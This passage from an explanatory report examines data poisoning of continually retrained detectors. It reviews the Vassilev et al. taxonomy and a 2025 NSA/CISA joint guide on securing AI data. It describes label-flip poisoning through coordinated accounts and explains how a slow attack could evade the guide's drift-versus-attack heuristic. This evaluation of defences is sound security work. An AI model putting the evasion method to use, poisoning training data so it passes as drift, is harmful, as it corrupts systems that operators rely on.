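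Surveys of practitioners can uncover attacks that companies never published, but respondents can report only what they noticed. A company that never checks its training data will honestly answer that it has seen no poisoning. A useful survey would therefore first ask whether and how the organisation looks for corrupted data. It would then ask separately about suspected corruption, confirmed attempts and measured harm, because a single question about "attacks" would mix all three.

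Vassilev and colleagues point out that in the real cases of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, the attackers acted after the system was already in use and relied on it to keep learning from new data. Operators can check their own systems for the same exposure, which any detector that retrains on votes, reports or uploads has. A detector trained once on data from a closed source avoids it, although someone could still have corrupted that source.

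### What official guidance asks for

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and creates no legal standard. They call for standard benchmarks and for testing new defences against attacks designed to break them, and they say researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. They set no pass mark for a poisoning test and recommend no acceptable level of risk, because that level depends on the application. Since most defences come without a proof, they suggest that even after testing, organisations may need other protections where a failure would be serious.

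The joint guide is more practical. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced the guide on 22 May and encouraged federal agencies, defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators to review it. The FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also contributed to the guide.

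NSA and its partners say that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. They recommend that operators use anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training, and clean the data before every training run. They also want operators to find near-duplicates, record where data came from, and keep training and evaluation data from overlapping.

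The guide sets no numerical thresholds for these checks, such as a minimum catch rate, a maximum attack success rate or a number of test runs. For large general-purpose models, it says that prescribing precise filtering methods is impractical at present, and that suppliers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. An operator could follow every recommendation and still have an undetected-harm rate of 12%, or not know its rate. Each operator has to set its own limit, which determines how many test runs it needs.

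Some of the recommended measures do little against false labels that arrive through normal channels. The guide advises operators to use cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the data changes) and digital signatures that identify who made a revision. These protect stored records against tampering, but if an adversary's 100 accounts vote that a threat is harmless, the platform will store, hash and sign the false label correctly. Recording the label's origin is still useful, because the platform can later find the other labels from those accounts.

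The guide also recommends adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. This is more likely to help against label flips than against backdoors, because the two kinds of attack respond very differently to more clean data.

The guide's advice on telling an attack from drift, the natural change in data over time, is its most questionable. NSA and its partners consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but an adversary who has read the guide can attack slowly to avoid suspicion. An operator who followed this rule would probably attribute the slow stream of 100 false labels a week to drift. A test grid should therefore include a slow attack and clean runs with real drift, and measure how often the operator's procedure confuses the two.
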